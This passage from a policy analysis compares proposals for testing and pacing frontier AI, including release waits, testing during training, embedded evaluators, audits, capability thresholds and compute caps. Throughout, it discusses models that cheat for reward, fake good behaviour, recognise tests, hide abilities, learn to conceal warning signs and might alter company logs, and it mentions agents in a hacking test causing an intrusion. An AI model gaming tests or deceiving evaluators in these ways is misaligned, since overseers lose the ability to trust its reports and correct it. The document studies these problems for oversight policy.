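Amodei's version would last longer but restrict only the model's use in improving future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps to the restriction, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt. An auditor with a list of hashes could check whether Anthropic keeps to the restriction, but only with access to records of which models staff were running.

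Neither a 14-day nor a 60-day wait would slow AI much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of accelerating AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on the group's assumptions and measure delay rather than safety, so a wait could still be worthwhile if testers found a problem during it.

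Wang's rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents were taking a hacking test at the time and the rule exempts safety tests. It would address the concern in *Beware delaying public deployment* about a widening gap between public and internal models. That essay favors publicly releasing models that are close to automating AI research before companies use them for that research. Outsiders would then see how a model behaves in real use much sooner, but criminals would also get access to it sooner.

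Delaying a release mainly gives testers more of the same evidence, but they could learn something new by using the time to build tests that the model does not recognise as tests. Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it lacked the time for such work. Ninety days might have been enough for Apollo, but not for the British institute's hardest hacking test, which took five months to build and secure.

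### Testing during training

A developer that tests a model during training can correct it before anyone relies on it. Anthropic has described how this might work. Researchers look for warning signs, including by studying the model's internal workings and by prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find signs that it tampers with its rewards or fakes good behaviour, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. If the problem keeps returning, they change their plans. The company keeps monitoring the model after it goes into use.

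Besides earlier tests, METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, so that they can prepare suitable precautions. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that rules should extend to the stage before development, partly because some dangerous abilities may appear only once a model is in use. Amodei's principle on risk assessment would make some of this compulsory, and OpenAI has argued for safety cases during advanced training runs.

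Testers would get new evidence if they examined training as well as the model's answers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that cheating had increased during a training run that sometimes rewarded it. A reviewer could have found this in the training records without getting the model to misbehave in a test.

But repeated retraining can also produce a model that passes the tests and still has bad aims. Suppose that 20% of attempts produce a model with bad aims, that the tests catch 90% of those models and never reject a good one, and that the developer starts again after every failure. The chance that the accepted model has bad aims is then about 2.4%. If the bad models recognise most tests and only half of these models are caught, the chance is 11%. If only a tenth are caught, it is 18%, compared with 20% without any test.

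Each retraining could also teach the model to hide the warning signs, so the tests would catch a smaller share of problems. A developer can reduce this risk by fixing the cause it found instead of training directly against the test, and by holding some tests back until the end. Outsiders would have to trust the company to do both unless a law gave them access to its training records.

### Making embedded evaluators compulsory

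Anthropic can end METR's access, and OpenAI set the limits on what its four assessors may examine. Amodei's third principle would require every leading developer to admit evaluators with access like that of employees. These evaluators could come from government or from government-licensed private organisations. Amodei argued for this in September by saying that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

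Apollo's plan for its work at OpenAI, reproduced by thezvi, shows how such evaluators could use training records and internal use as well as tests. A model might recognise the tests and behave well, but it cannot change the record of what its training rewarded. During internal use, the model is doing real work. It might still behave well because it knows it is being monitored, but it would have to do so for months and across many kinds of task. Of all the proposals, this one would add the most evidence that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real use.

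Hot Air's main objection is that the evaluators would not be independent. It argues that people in the same small movement as Anthropic's leaders built or funded most of the organisations able to do the work, so requiring evaluations by law would put Anthropic's associates inside its competitors. METR's refusal of money from AI companies weakens this objection, but the pool of qualified testers is small. Speakers on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed METR's "monopoly on trust" and the $10 million available to CAISI.

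Government examiners, or evaluators chosen by an agency, would answer part of the objection. Building either system to the scale of banking supervision would take years, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

Access also does not give evaluators the power to act on what they find. If embedded evaluators had told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, the company could still have released it. To close this gap, a law would have to require the company to respond to the findings, allow evaluators to publish them, or allow the government to block the release.

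### Audits with a duty to publish

From 2028, Illinois will require audits that check whether a company kept its own promises. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, would have developers regularly use independent evaluators and publish risk reports as well as test results. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* says that risk reports would appear at least every six months and that companies would face civil penalties for false statements. It also says that evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system would rate and assign evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

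Assigning auditors to developers, rather than letting developers choose them, would address a weakness in nearly every current arrangement. Auditors could also check facts about a company that no test of a model can reveal, such as whether staff paused a run after a serious alert or whether OpenAI's advanced training is really offline. A model's ability to recognise tests would not affect these findings, although a model that could alter the company's logs might.

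An audit provides much less evidence about the model's own conduct. If a company promised 1,000 runs of a sabotage test, an auditor could confirm that the company had completed them even if the model had recognised every run as a test. Other experts could notice the problem if the report were published with enough detail and the company had not redacted the relevant parts. Amodei's outline would let developers share some sensitive material with evaluators and regulators without publishing it.

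Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even when testing tools are open to everyone, an outsider cannot confirm that the tested model is the one people are using or that the published transcript is complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, compares this with operating systems, where outsiders can now check the hash of each component. Hashes would make an audit harder to fake but would not improve a weak test.

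### Limits on the pace of development

Under Amodei's fifth principle, a qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each. It could block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. The principle goes beyond his call in June for mandatory tests and a power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

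The case for making such limits binding rests on competition. In the race model described earlier, a company that takes more care than its rivals may lose to them, but a legal limit would hold back the rivals too. Anthropic, for example, says it has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

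The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatories. They did not endorse Amodei's later plan, and some sympathetic experts doubt that Anthropic will fight for it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), agreed with much of Amodei's essay but said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft. That draft would have let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei rejects that limit in his essay and has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

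These limits would not stop models from recognising tests, and the agency would still need tests to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards worked. A model that hid its abilities could be rated below the threshold, and one that recognised the safety tests could pass them even if its safeguards did not work.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an auditor would verify the figures. In their illustration, the capped share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed capacity goes to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A model could not defeat the cap by behaving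 well, because the cap does not depend on the model's answers. However, companies could mislabel their research, and the figures would not show whether a particular model was safe. The delay would help only if researchers used it to develop better tests and safeguards.

### Objections to binding rules

American law would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan could not slow AI because China would keep developing it, and notes that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

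Several researchers reply that the two countries' progress is linked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods. If American companies delayed releases by six more months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from. This argument applies best to delays before public release. Limits on research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it, according to the article.

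Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American research would leave less for China to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts more weight on computing power and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. That advantage could shrink if export controls fail, which is one reason Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres. An agreement with China would answer the objection more fully, but David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the technical tools for checking compliance are not ready.

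Official approval could also make people trust a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's dangers, so case-by-case regulation could become "safety-washing". The risk of misplaced trust is greatest under rules that end with a model officially passing. Wang's waiting period ends after a set time, so completing it doesn't certify anything about the model, although a company might still advertise that its model had done so. Regulators could reduce misplaced trust by publishing what the tests did not cover, as UK AISI did with Claude Opus 4.6.

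A related objection is that the science is too young to write into law. Semafor compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation. Nathan Lambert, another speaker on *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. That would make Wang's rule hard to apply, because it depends on deciding when one model is "substantially more capable" than another. METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by requiring time and access for testing, along with honest disclosure, and letting an agency choose and replace the tests, but the problem remains if they want the agency to block unsafe models.

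Strict rules may also favor the companies that can best afford lawyers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argued in a reply quoted by Freedom Bunker that large developers would write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could block a model. Amodei answers the first charge by saying that the rules he supports fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. Which companies the rules cover depends largely on the compute threshold. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that sample legislation from Anthropic would set it at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. If so, it would reach smaller companies that those laws exempt.

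Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but sees that as a reason not to let the head of a leading AI company set the terms. But Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes giving that power to government. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, he would also let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees with him on state rules and liability.

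Other critics think the proposals are much too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. A pause would avoid the need to decide whether the next model had passed its tests, but lawmakers would face that question again when they ended the pause.

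Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but even his own plan would be hard to enact. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs. But overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 votes, and Democrats will have 56 seats. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower bipartisan measures, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and better security against theft. Incident reports and whistleblowers could provide evidence from real use that running the same kind of test for longer would not.

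The table compares the main proposals on the assumption that a law makes each one compulsory.

| Proposal | Time | Access | Validity | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before internal use | Yes | No | Only if testers use the wait to build better tests | Covers internal use but not training | Sets a minimum wait; requires no pass |
| Testing during training | Spreads the work over a longer period | Only if outsiders can see training records | Partly, through those records | Yes | Makes earlier tests a duty |
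| Embedded evaluators | Yes, they are there throughout | Yes | Partly, through records of training and real use | Yes | Gives a right of entry but no power to stop a release |
| Independent audits with publication | No | To the company's records | Little for the model; more for the company's conduct | Can cover every stage, but often afterwards | Penalties for false statements |
| Thresholds with a power to block | Indirectly, by delaying models that lack safeguards | No | No, it depends on other tests | Yes | Yes, including a power to stop training |
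| Cap on computing power for research | Indirectly, by slowing progress | To figures on computing use | Avoids the problem but does not test the model | Yes | Yes, through a binding cap |
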